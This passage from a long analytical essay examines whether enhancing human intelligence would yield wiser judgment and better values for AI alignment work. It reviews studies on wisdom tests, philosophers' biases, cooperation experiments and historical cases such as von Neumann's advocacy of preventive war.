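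Rules can have a larger effect. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit from the treatment. After 2000, when researchers had to declare in advance which result they would count, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. Other things changed over the same period, and the easiest improvements in treatment may already have been made. But the size of the fall suggests that many of the earlier researchers had been choosing the results they liked, honestly or not, and that a rule could stop this without making researchers more intelligent.

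Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably respond that a clinical trial eventually produces a result. Declaring a prediction in advance doesn't help if the first real test of an alignment proposal is a superintelligence that kills everyone. For theoretical work, institutions would have to rely on critics. Critics may help, because people notice other people's biases more easily than their own, a pattern called the bias blind spot. But they are less useful if they all share the same hope, as everyone working on alignment may, so some of them should have a reason to want the proposal to fail.

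An institution can also test its critics. In 2010, a few members of the LIGO collaboration, which was searching for gravitational waves, secretly added a fake signal to the data. Their colleagues analysed it for months and prepared a paper before learning that it was fake. Alignment researchers could similarly plant a serious error in a safety argument and count how many reviewers find it. They could run the same test on enhanced researchers before trusting their judgment.

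## Is wisdom something other than intelligence?

Besides showing myside bias, clever people can judge badly by misreading the people around them, overlooking how a decision will affect others, or giving confident advice about situations they don't understand. Psychologists who study wisdom usually define it as good reasoning about hard human problems, marked by humility, balance between viewpoints and moral concern. They have had formal tests of it since 1990. More intelligent people do slightly better on some of these tests and no better on others, but the tests are poor, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem about whether wisdom differs from intelligence.

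### The Berlin interviews

Paul Baltes and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development treated wisdom as a form of expertise, like skill at chess, but about how to live. In their tests, an interviewer reads out a short dilemma about an unnamed person, and the participant thinks aloud about it. The dilemmas have no correct answer, so trained raters score a transcript on five criteria.

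In one problem, a person looks back over their life and realizes that they have not achieved what they once wanted to. What could they consider and do? Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, used this problem in Austria and gave examples of what raters hope to hear:

| Criterion | Example of a good point |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Old people often look back to find meaning or a pattern in their lives, while younger people have other reasons |
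| Procedural knowledge | The person could look for things they did achieve, and ask why some plans failed |
| Awareness of context | A young person has more chances to change goals or methods than an old one |
| Tolerance of different values | A goal that matters greatly to one person may mean nothing to their husband or wife, and neither of them is simply right |
| Handling uncertainty | So much can happen in a life that it is hard to advise even people one knows well |

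An answer scores low if it treats the case as simple. Someone who said that such people should stop feeling sorry for themselves and work harder would score badly on all five criteria, because the advice assumes that everyone in this position has the same problem, the same values and enough time left.

None of the criteria covers moral concern, so a con artist who understood people well could score highly. The criterion about values also rewards tolerance whether or not it is justified. Another Berlin problem concerns a 15-year-old girl who wants to marry right away. A participant who rejected child marriage in every circumstance would probably lose marks, even if they were right.

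### Conflicts and questionnaires

Igor Grossmann and colleagues give people more detailed situations to reason about. Participants read a newspaper article about a conflict in society, or a letter to an advice column about a personal one, and describe how they think it will unfold and why. Raters check the answers for what Grossmann calls wise reasoning, which means considering the views of everyone involved, expecting circumstances to change, foreseeing more than one outcome, admitting the limits of one's knowledge, and looking for a compromise and a resolution.

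Questionnaires are much cheaper. People rate how far they agree with statements such as "I always try to look at all sides of a problem." But wise people may rate themselves lower than foolish people do, because they are more aware of their own faults. To reduce this problem, Monika Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale includes statements that sound harmless but count against anyone who agrees, such as "ignorance is bliss". Its scores still correlate 0.27 with measures of how much people present themselves in a good light. In a newer questionnaire, people report how they thought during one particular conflict with a friend, and its scores have a correlation close to zero with such measures.

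For thirty years, almost every team studying wisdom defined it differently. A task force of wisdom researchers met in 2019 to find common ground, and in 2020 it published a model with two parts. One is a way of thinking: knowing the limits of one's knowledge, considering and balancing several viewpoints, and fitting the solution to the situation. The other is moral aspiration, which means wanting to balance one's own interests against other people's, to find the truth, and to recognize a shared humanity with outsiders.

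Whether wisdom is separate from intelligence is partly a matter of definition. *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving* (Glück, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) lists several recent models of wisdom that combine earlier ones. One of them makes intelligence and creative thinking a component of wisdom, while the task force's model doesn't mention intelligence.

### How closely wisdom follows intelligence

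*Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) combined 56 correlations between wisdom and intelligence from 17 groups of people. About four in ten came from unpublished work, and these were as strong on average as the published ones, so selective publication probably did not distort the results. All eight wisdom tests it covered are older than the task force's model.

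| Wisdom measure | Correlation with intelligence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.17 |
| All tests scored by raters | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| Berlin interviews | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Grossmann's conflicts | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| All questionnaires | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

Intelligence accounts for about 5% of the variation in Berlin scores and just over 1% of the variation in wisdom scores overall. The Berlin interviews were the only measure that, on its own, had a statistically significant link with intelligence. Openness, the personality trait of curiosity about new ideas and experiences, predicted scores on the rater-scored tests about as well as intelligence did, with a correlation of 0.18.

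Errors in the tests make any true correlation look weaker. In the Austrian study, pairs of trained students rated the same Berlin answers, and their ratings correlated at 0.47 to 0.72, depending on the criterion. If 60% of the variation in wisdom scores and 90% of the variation in intelligence scores reflects real differences between people, the true correlation is the measured one divided by 0.73, the square root of 0.6 × 0.9. The 0.15 for rater-scored tests would become 0.20, and the 0.22 for the Berlin interviews would become 0.30. Even then, most of the variation in wisdom would be unrelated to intelligence.

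Wisdom is more strongly linked to crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge such as vocabulary, than to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles. Dong and colleagues found that wisdom had a correlation of 0.21 with the first and 0.07 with the second. In *The Ontogenetic Course and Multicomponent Nature of Wise Reasoning*, a thesis at York University in Toronto, Darboh combined 22 studies and also found positive links with both, the stronger one again with crystallised intelligence. Darboh found no link between wisdom and memory, attention or executive function, the ability to plan and to control one's own thinking. The two analyses probably share many studies, so they don't fully confirm each other.

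The link with vocabulary may exist because bright people learn more from experience and so build up more knowledge about life over the years. Raters may also give higher scores to people who express themselves well. Two of the five Berlin criteria measure knowledge, so part of the link is built into the test. Dong and colleagues examined one influence at a time and can't say whether crystallised intelligence correlates with wisdom in general or mainly with Berlin scores.

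Tests that mix both types of intelligence, as most IQ tests do, barely correlated with wisdom in either analysis. Dong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.03. This is odd, because each type correlates with wisdom on its own, so a test that combines them should too. The studies that used mixed tests may have paired them with wisdom measures that have little to do with intelligence.

### Does wisdom require a minimum of intelligence?

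Intelligence could be necessary for wisdom even though the two are only weakly correlated. For example, if nobody below average intelligence can be wise, but most people above it aren't wise either, intelligence will predict wisdom poorly.

In 2022, Dong and Fournier tested whether wisdom requires a minimum level of intelligence. Researchers look for such a minimum by checking whether people with low intelligence and high wisdom are missing from the data. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Dong, Weststrate and Fournier write that wisdom seems to require only average intelligence, and that beyond this level "intelligence ceases to matter".

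Their evidence for a lower limit doesn't show that extra intelligence is useless above it. Even if nobody with low intelligence is very wise, wisdom could still rise slightly with every additional IQ point. The claim that extra intelligence stops helping resembles the old one that IQ stops mattering for creative achievement above 120, which larger studies of very able people did not support. To test it, psychologists would have to give wisdom interviews to a large group whose IQs range from average to extremely high. The people Stanley's talent search found as children would be a good group to start with.

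### Are wise people happier than clever ones?

In *A route to well-being* (2013), Grossmann and colleagues reported some of the best-known evidence that wise reasoning and intelligence relate differently to well-being. They gave a random sample of Americans conflict problems to reason about. Those who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships, brooded less and lived longer, even after the researchers controlled for social class, verbal ability and several personality traits. Intelligence was not associated with well-being.

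Later evidence for the link with happiness is weaker. When Dong and colleagues combined all the studies that used Grossmann's problems, the correlation between wise reasoning and happiness and life satisfaction was −0.01 (confidence interval −0.16 to 0.14). A small benefit is still possible, but the 2013 result does not firmly establish that wise reasoning makes people happy.

Wisdom measured by questionnaire has a much stronger link with happiness, at 0.33, but this is hard to interpret. *Looking Beyond Linear* notes that Ardelt regards high well-being as a core characteristic of very wise people. A happy person is therefore likely to score high on Ardelt's questionnaire for reasons that may have little to do with judgment.

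### Why the tests disagree

If two tests measure the same thing, people who do well on one should do well on the other. Two good IQ tests typically correlate at around 0.8, but wisdom tests usually correlate with each other at only 0.2 to 0.4. In *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, Glück and Weststrate (2022) compare their field to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and describe different animals. They add that there is no outside standard for who is wise, so researchers can't check which test is best.

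Whether older people appear wiser than younger ones depends on the test. People over 60 tend to do worse than younger adults in the Berlin interviews, and the decline in fluid intelligence in later life explains part of the difference. On Grossmann's conflict problems, however, older people tend to do better. The Berlin results therefore suggest that wisdom depends on the sort of ability that IQ tests measure, while Grossmann's suggest that people can gain wisdom as they lose some of that ability.

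The correlations between wisdom and personal values are just as inconsistent. *Wisdom and value orientations* compared people's values with their scores on six measures of wisdom. One measure had six significant correlations with values, another had five, and three had none.

Glück and colleagues also tried to identify wise people without a test, by asking newspaper readers and radio listeners in the Austrian province of Carinthia to nominate anyone they considered particularly wise. They compared 47 of the nominees with 123 other residents. The nominees had larger vocabularies, and 38% of them had a university degree, compared with 13% of the others, but they did no better on puzzles that test fluid intelligence. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, and people may tend to nominate acquaintances who are educated and speak well. Still, if wisdom depended heavily on raw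 reasoning ability, the nominees should have done noticeably better on the puzzles.

### Capable but not wiser

*HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT's collection of arguments against enhancement, includes one based on the gap between intelligence and wisdom. If a three-year-old suddenly became as strong as an adult, the result would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Humanity is already in danger because capable people develop powerful technology unwisely. If IQ and wisdom are unrelated, raising IQ alone would produce more capable people who are no wiser, and so increase the danger.

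TsviBT thinks judgment and wisdom are hard cognitive tasks, so more brainpower should help with them. Deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery, for example, means working out who might use it, how they would respond to one another, and what could go wrong years later. A person who can keep more of this in mind is more likely to decide well.

The answer depends on what "intelligence" means. TsviBT defines it broadly, as the ability to solve any problem that is mainly limited by thinking, and explicitly includes wisdom, good judgment and empathy. By this definition, someone who becomes more intelligent in every respect also becomes wiser. But in practice TsviBT would still aim to raise IQ. The argument for brainpower therefore uses the broad meaning, while the available methods would raise something narrower.

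The Berlin results are the best evidence for TsviBT's side. More intelligent people give somewhat wiser advice about difficult problems, and Dong and colleagues note that studies rarely find them less wise. The comparison with a strong child is also flawed, because intelligence, unlike strength, helps people foresee harm at least a little.

The other results favour the critics. Intelligence has little or no relationship with wise reasoning as Grossmann measures it, or with the wisdom people report in their daily lives. The critics could be right even if raising IQ made people wiser, because the danger would still grow if wisdom increased much more slowly than the ability to build powerful technology. The weak correlations suggest that it would, but comparisons between people cannot establish what deliberately raising IQ would do.

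Berlin scores may also overstate how much intelligence helps in real life. Participants give their best advice about a stranger in a quiet room. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier acknowledge in their SPSP summary that they don't know whether intelligent people act as wisely when the dilemma is their own. In a related test from Bremen, people think aloud about themselves, including how they behave in difficult situations. Scores on that test have a correlation of only 0.08 with intelligence, which could be chance. A researcher deciding whether their own AI design is safe is doing something much closer to the Bremen test than to the Berlin one.

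Glück and Weststrate's theory could partly reconcile the two sides. They think people need knowledge and reasoning skills to act wisely, but can use them in a difficult situation only if they stay calm, remain open to other views and care about the people involved. Someone who feels threatened may understand the problem well in theory and still act foolishly. If they are right, extra intelligence would help some people a great deal and others hardly at all. If intelligence and wisdom correlated at 0.3 among the half of the population who stay calm and open, and at zero among the rest, the overall correlation would be about 0.15, which is what Dong and colleagues found for tests scored by raters. This split is only an illustration, and many others would give the same overall correlation.

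In support of the critics, one reader of TsviBT's post argued that strategic competence, the ability to recognize what matters most and act on it, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Assuming their own IQ was 145, the reader estimated that about 11 million people are more intelligent, and said that almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI. Another reader objected that 11 million was too high, because average scores are lower in many countries than in those where test makers calibrate IQ tests.

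The conclusion would not follow even if the figure were right. Almost nobody of any IQ works on the danger from AI, so it is more useful to compare the share of people who work on it at each level of intelligence. Those who work on it are probably far more intelligent than average. Many brilliant people may also have considered the danger and decided it is small, in which case not working on it would be poor strategy only if they are wrong.

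The studies on both sides measure wisdom through marriages, family quarrels, disappointments and conflicts between groups. None of them tests the judgments that alignment researchers most need to get right, such as whether to trust a proof that nobody can test, or when to abandon an approach after ten years. Intelligence could matter more for those decisions than for a family quarrel because they are more technical, or less if the main difficulty is admitting that ten years of work have failed.

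### Why a better test would matter

To build a polygenic score for wisdom, geneticists would have to measure wisdom in a very large number of people. Studies of the genetics of intelligence have used hundreds of thousands. Wisdom interviews are far too slow for this. Glück and colleagues spent about three hours interviewing each participant and, to save money, transcribed and rated the interviews of only 94 of the 170.

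Geneticists would probably have to use questionnaires instead, and might end up selecting for the wrong trait. Dong and colleagues found that people who describe themselves as wise also tend to describe themselves as sociable, agreeable and emotionally stable. None of these traits predicted people's scores on wisdom tests graded by raters. Parents who chose embryos using a genetic score based on questionnaires might therefore get more sociable and agreeable children without better judgment.

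Wisdom training would also be hard to evaluate. A reader of TsviBT's post suggested that wisdom is easier to teach than other mental abilities, though harder to increase through drugs or genetics. TsviBT also thinks that better ideas, combined with some intelligence, could make people wiser. But a teacher could coach students to do well in the Berlin interviews by telling them to mention age, culture and uncertainty in every answer. Without a test that predicts how people behave when something is at stake, nobody could easily tell whether a course had made students wiser or only taught them to sound wise.

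The same reader wished for a "WQ test" that would measure wisdom as IQ tests measure intelligence, and TsviBT was interested in working out how to make one. Such a test would help even people who want to raise only IQ, because they need to know whether their methods damage anything else. Suppose a method raised intelligence but lowered wisdom by a fifth of a standard deviation. If 60% of the variation in interview scores reflected real differences in wisdom, researchers would need about 1,300 interviews, half of them with enhanced people, for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. The first groups of enhanced people would probably be much smaller than that, so the loss could easily go unnoticed.

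## Do more intelligent people reason better about philosophy and values?

Even if researchers could make an AI system pursue any goal, someone would still have to choose the goal. Choosing one means taking a position on questions philosophers have argued about for centuries, such as whose suffering counts and whether killing is worse than letting die. Some advocates of enhancement hope that smarter people could settle these questions, or at least find out how to settle them.

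### Wei Dai's hope

Wei Dai, the guest in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, is a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and cryptocurrency. Dai would like a superintelligent AI to answer the great philosophical questions, but doesn't know how anyone could tell whether its answers were right. Dai therefore thinks the most promising plan is to pause AI, enhance human intelligence genetically, and have the enhanced people solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how to tell good answers from bad ones. They could then hand the rest of philosophy to AI, or decide for themselves what to do next.

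In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai contrasts philosophy with mathematics. Mathematicians can end an argument with a proof, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing mistakes. Philosophers keep answering arguments with counterarguments, and nobody knows how many rounds they need. Dai compares philosophy to an imaginary computer that can revise its output any number of times. It may eventually settle on the right answer, but an observer can't tell whether the current answer is final.

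Good philosophers judge which lines of argument are worth following instead of examining every one, so greater intelligence would help mainly by improving that judgment. Being able to examine more lines would help less, because their number multiplies with each round of replies. If every argument has three serious replies, there are about 59,000 lines after ten rounds, and a person who could examine ten times as many would get only two rounds further.

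Philosophical debates have sometimes ended when someone found a method for settling them. Questions about matter and motion belonged to philosophy until people learned to test the answers by experiment. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church separately replaced the vague question of what a person can compute by following rules with exact definitions, which turned out to be equivalent. Dai hopes somebody can find such a method for philosophy itself. There is precedent for this hope, since the people who made the earlier advances were often extremely able.

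Others doubt that philosophy needs a special solution. The philosopher Timothy Williamson considers it a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural science. If Williamson is right, intelligence should help philosophers about as much as it helps other scientists. A critic who replied to Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) thinks people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. The critic expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking hard in isolation, and also suspects that there is no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai has considered this possibility and wishes more people would study it.

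*The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) argues that more time to think, which a pause would provide, is not the main thing people lack. The post claims that humans themselves "aren't safe" as builders or overseers of powerful AI. If so, enhanced humans would have to reason better than people do today, not just faster.

### How philosophers judge trolley problems

Moral philosophers often test a theory against imagined cases. Psychologists have found that irrelevant details change ordinary people's judgments of such cases, and many philosophers have replied that their training protects them from this effect.

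Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* tested this reply on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Everyone read two stories about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In one, somebody flips a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead. In the other, somebody stops it by pushing a hiker into its path or, in another version, dropping a person through a trapdoor.

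The order of the stories made a large difference. The share of participants who rated pushing and switching as morally equal was 24% when the switch came first and 45% when the push came first. Philosophers were swayed about as much as other academics. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated their two stories as equal rose from 26% when the switch came first to 56% when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, it rose from 42% to 52%. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, but they showed no sign of being less affected by the order.

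Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used a famous problem about a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read the same options described as deaths, with either 600 people dying for certain or a three in four chance that all 800 die. Across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers preferred the gamble when the options described people being saved, and 79% did when they described people dying. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

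Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest but were just as inconsistent. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these problems, or said they already had a stable opinion, were no more consistent.

The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the disease results may be rational, because "200 people will be saved" can mean at least 200. But then the wording should affect people the same way each time, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the effect weakened when participants had just read a similar problem with the opposite wording. The results surprised them, and they still doubt that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem, would change her verdict if the stories came in a different order.

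Other experiments have mostly had similar results. Tobia and colleagues (2013) found that philosophers' moral judgments depended on whether they imagined themselves or somebody else in the situation. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) reported that expertise did not remove the influence of personality on judgments about free will. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, notes that later studies have confirmed the order effects. But Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, who tested ethicists for five biases, found them slightly less prone than the public to some of these.

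The evidence that order affects philosophers' principles is weaker, and a theory someone has defended for twenty years is different from a quick rating. In an earlier experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the share of philosophers who endorsed the doctrine of double effect also varied with the order of the cases, from 46% to 62%. The doctrine holds that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing them as a side effect. In the larger experiment, the share was 59% with one order and 62% with the other, a difference small enough to be chance.

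These experiments tested the effect of training rather than intelligence. Nobody took an IQ test, and the philosophers were probably not much more intelligent than the other academics. Stanovich and West provide more direct evidence. When each student saw only one version of the disease problem, the wording swayed those with high SAT scores as easily as everyone else. When students saw both versions, the more able ones more often noticed that the options were the same and answered consistently. As with myside bias, intelligence helped people who had a cue that something needed checking.

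### Do careful thinkers agree with each other?

If better thinking leads towards the truth in philosophy, good thinkers should tend to end up with the same views. Byrd looked for this pattern in *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* (2022) using reflection tests, whose questions have a wrong answer that seems right at first. For example, a shop sells a bat and a ball for $1.10 in total, and the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball. When asked for the price of the ball, many people say 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

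Byrd's main study had 705 participants, about 40% of whom had or were studying for a doctorate in philosophy. They stated their positions on 19 philosophical questions and took a 14-question reflection test. Some of the correlations with correct answers were substantial:

| Philosophical view | Correlation with reflection score |
|---|---|
| God does not exist | 0.35 |
| The mind is physical | 0.29 |
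| Egalitarian rather than libertarian politics | 0.24 |
| Science describes reality | 0.23 |
| Turn the trolley to save five people | 0.19 |
| There are moral facts | 0.08 |
| Deontology rather than consequentialism | 0.00 |

One of the deepest divisions in ethics is between consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and deontologists, who think some actions are wrong even when the results are good. Reflective people were no more likely to be on one side than the other. However, a separate survey of 314 professional philosophers found that those more interested in numbers leaned towards consequentialism, so there may be a slight link between reflectiveness and consequentialism in some groups.

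Most of the correlations disappeared after Byrd controlled for education, personality, age, gender, mathematical skill and other factors, leaving only those with views about God, science and the meaning of names. But IQ tests partly measure mathematical and logical skill, so controlling for them removes some of the effect of intelligence. The uncorrected figures may therefore be a better guide to whether more intelligent people hold different views, though they don't show that intelligence is the reason. Agreement among intelligent people also wouldn't prove that a view is true.

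In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers for their views. About 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31% consequentialism, and 37% virtue ethics, though they could choose more than one. They agreed more about the trolley problem, where 63% would flip the switch and 13% would not.

Philosophers also disagree about Newcomb's problem, which concerns what it means to choose rationally. You can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one, which always contains a thousand dollars. An extremely reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. In 2020, 39% of philosophers surveyed would take both boxes and 31% only the closed one. Among those who picked a side, about 60% favored taking both in 2009 and 56% in 2020, so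 philosophers still disagreed after eleven more years of debate.

Dai could take these results as support, since perhaps professional philosophers need to be more intelligent to settle such questions. A critic could reply that the questions have no answers, or that philosophers start from different intuitions that reasoning can't reconcile. One test would be whether philosophers near the very top of the ability range agree more than the others do. Byrd's zero for ethical theory is discouraging, but a 14-question test cannot identify people at that level.

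### Intelligence and cooperation

People's values also show in how they treat each other. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. In each round, two players separately chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 48 units, and if both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player 12. After each round the pair had a 75% chance of playing again, so a game lasted four rounds on average. When the game ended, everyone got a new partner.

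The researchers had secretly sorted the students into sessions by their scores on a reasoning test. Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the high scorers cooperated 80 to 90% of the time, while the low scorers cooperated about 40% and earned less.

Cooperation is the clever choice because defecting against a cooperative partner gains a player only two units. If the partner defects from then on, the player loses 23 units in every later round, and there are three more rounds on average. Lower-scoring students still defected more often than higher-scoring students, even after a round in which both players had cooperated. In games where breaking an agreement offered no immediate gain, the lower- and higher-scoring students kept to it equally well.

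But the high scorers don't seem to have been kinder. The two groups were about equally likely to say they cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50%, which left less time to recover from trusting the wrong person, cooperation was low in both groups except in one unusual session. Agreeableness, the trait of being warm and considerate, made students more cooperative from the first round, but this effect faded.

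Intelligence can also hinder cooperation when people know about it. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because the more intelligent players trusted partners of lower ability less. In a game where players wanted to coordinate but favored different outcomes, the more intelligent ones tried to force their preferred outcome. Enhanced people and everybody else would presumably know about the enhancement, so this experiment may be closer to their situation than the one in which nobody knew the players' intelligence.

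### Clever children and liberal adults

In *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008), Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale compared the intelligence of 7,070 British children at age 10 with their attitudes at 30. They report that the more intelligent children tended to grow up less racist, more socially liberal, more supportive of working women and more trusting of democracy. Education accounted for part of the link, since brighter children got more qualifications, but the social class of their jobs accounted for none of it. Schoon's *Social status, cognitive ability, and educational attainment* (2010) describes a similar study of 8,804 people born twelve years earlier, in which political trust was largely separate from liberal attitudes.

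*Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) compared siblings in more than 300 families and found that the sibling with the higher IQ or polygenic score tended to be more liberal. Comparing siblings controls for the possibility that bright children simply have more liberal parents. Edwards told PsyPost that genetic differences in intelligence may play a part, but that the reason is unknown (PsyPost's *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism*).

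Whether this counts as better reasoning about values depends partly on whether one shares the values. The word "enlightened" in the title fits only if one does. Most people would agree that less racism is an improvement, but intelligent people may also be quicker to pick up whatever educated people around them believe. In the early twentieth century, many educated people in Britain and America believed in eugenics, including the statistician Ronald Fisher and the economist John Maynard Keynes. In a piece carried by Nordot, Edwards points out that both clever and dull people once fought over the divine right of kings and the correct dress of the clergy.

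Some people have reasoned their way to moral views before their societies accepted them. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued around 1785 that sex between men should not be a crime, when it could still be punished by hanging, and his principle that suffering is bad whoever suffers led him to take the suffering of animals seriously. British children born in 1970 grew up as educated opinion was becoming more liberal, so the clever ones may have become more liberal by conforming. To separate reasoning from conformity, researchers could check whether clever children in very conservative societies also grow up more liberal than their parents.

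### Do ethicists behave better?

Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust spent years comparing ethics professors with their colleagues. Ethicists voted about as often as other professors, answered students' emails about as reliably, and were no more courteous at conferences. Ethics books of the sort that mainly professors and advanced students borrow were about 50% more likely to be missing from libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy. *(Philosophical) Disagreements are not Rational*, a blog post, cites the work on voting, library books and courtesy as evidence that philosophers share most people's failings.

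The clearest gap between belief and behaviour concerned meat. In a survey, 60% of ethicists said it was morally bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other subjects. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. These differences could be due to chance.

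Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues, but this time they reported eating less meat. Moral arguments can also affect people who are new to them. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 university students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or charity. The share of campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who discussed meat, and didn't change among those who discussed charity.

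Ethicists are probably about as intelligent as other professors, so comparing them with their colleagues is again better evidence about the effects of training than about those of intelligence. The comparison also shows why better moral reasoning may not be enough. Even if smarter people worked out exactly what an AI should value, they would still have to act on the answer when that meant losing money, status or their life's work.

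### Nuremberg and von Neumann

In 1945, the American prison psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an IQ test to 21 of the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg. They averaged 128. Hjalmar Schacht, the former economics minister, had the highest score, 143, and Hermann Göring scored 138. Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper, had the lowest, 106.

These scores show that high intelligence doesn't guarantee decent values, though few advocates of enhancement think it does. They can't show whether intelligence makes cruelty more or less likely, because most people who run a government, an army or a central bank are well above average in intelligence, and a group of leaders on trial will be too, whatever they did. The three men whom the court acquitted, including Schacht, averaged 136, while the eleven it sentenced to death averaged 126. This is weak evidence that intelligence improves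 values, because the groups are tiny and cleverer men may have kept further from the crimes or defended themselves better. A fair test would compare officials who took part with officials of similar rank who refused.

John von Neumann's politics matter more here because people often cite him as an example of what enhancement could produce. Around 1950 he favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, which had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. After his death, *Life* magazine reported him as saying that if others proposed bombing the Soviets at five o'clock that day, he would ask "why not one o'clock?"

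His reasoning was logical. If war is certain to come and the enemy grows stronger every year, the best time to fight is now. But the conclusion depends on war being certain, and the Cold War ended without that war. We can't tell how much of that was luck. Still, a man who helped found game theory was ready to kill millions of people based on a forecast that he could not check and that turned out to be wrong. President Truman, who had no college degree, publicly rejected preventive war in September 1950.

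Von Neumann sounded different five years later, in his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?" (quoted in Nielsen 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*). He expected no complete solution to the dangers of new technology, only "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", and said the human qualities required were patience, flexibility and intelligence. He may have become wiser, or he may only have noticed that attacking the Soviet Union was now much riskier, because it had tested a thermonuclear weapon in 1953.

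Von Neumann's case shows that extraordinary mathematical ability can coexist with a terrible political judgment, but one case can't show how often people of his ability judge badly. Some American officers and politicians with far less ability also wanted to strike first, and the logician Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war. Albert Einstein, by contrast, opposed the arms race. If a few enhanced people had the power to act for everyone, even one mistake like von Neumann's could be disastrous.

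### Do better values follow from understanding?

Socrates held that nobody does wrong willingly, so anyone who understood what was good would do it. Many later philosophers have thought that moral truths exist and that people can find them by reasoning, as they find mathematical truths. On this view, smarter people should find more of them. Yudkowsky believed something similar when he set out in 2000 to build a superintelligence.

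David Hume thought that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not what to want. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this idea to AI as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent AI might have no final goal except making paperclips.

Even on Hume's view, greater intelligence can help people act better. Many bad actions rest on false beliefs about their effects or about the people they harm, and a more intelligent person is more likely to correct such beliefs. People also hold conflicting values without noticing. Someone who cares about suffering and learns how farmers raise pigs may change their diet without acquiring any new basic value. Because most people start with some sympathy for others, extra intelligence could improve their conduct even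 if it would not improve the conduct of a mind that started without any. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this when they describe enhanced humans as "pre-aligned".

The evidence fits Hume somewhat better. The high scorers in the cooperation experiment were better at getting what they wanted, but their stated motives were no nobler. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined studies of psychopathy, narcissism and the willingness to manipulate others, and found almost no link between these traits and intelligence. If understanding reliably produced concern for others, psychopaths should be noticeably less intelligent. Defenders of moral truth can answer that IQ tests don't measure moral understanding, and that people within the normal range may all be too limited to see the truth clearly.

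In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards the view that there are moral facts, and 26% rejected it or leaned against it. But even a philosopher who has found a moral fact may ignore it, as the meat-eating ethicists apparently did.

If there are no moral facts to find, careful thought could drive people further apart. Dai once discussed with another forum user whether they would want someone else to do their philosophy for them. Dai mainly wanted the answers, while the other user thought the whole point of philosophy was to have something of one's own to say. The other user wondered whether this small difference would lead them to very different values if each kept reflecting. Enhanced people could diverge in the same way, but faster. It would then matter a great deal who they were and whether their outlooks varied, because intelligence alone would not make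 them agree.

### Should moral enhancement come first?

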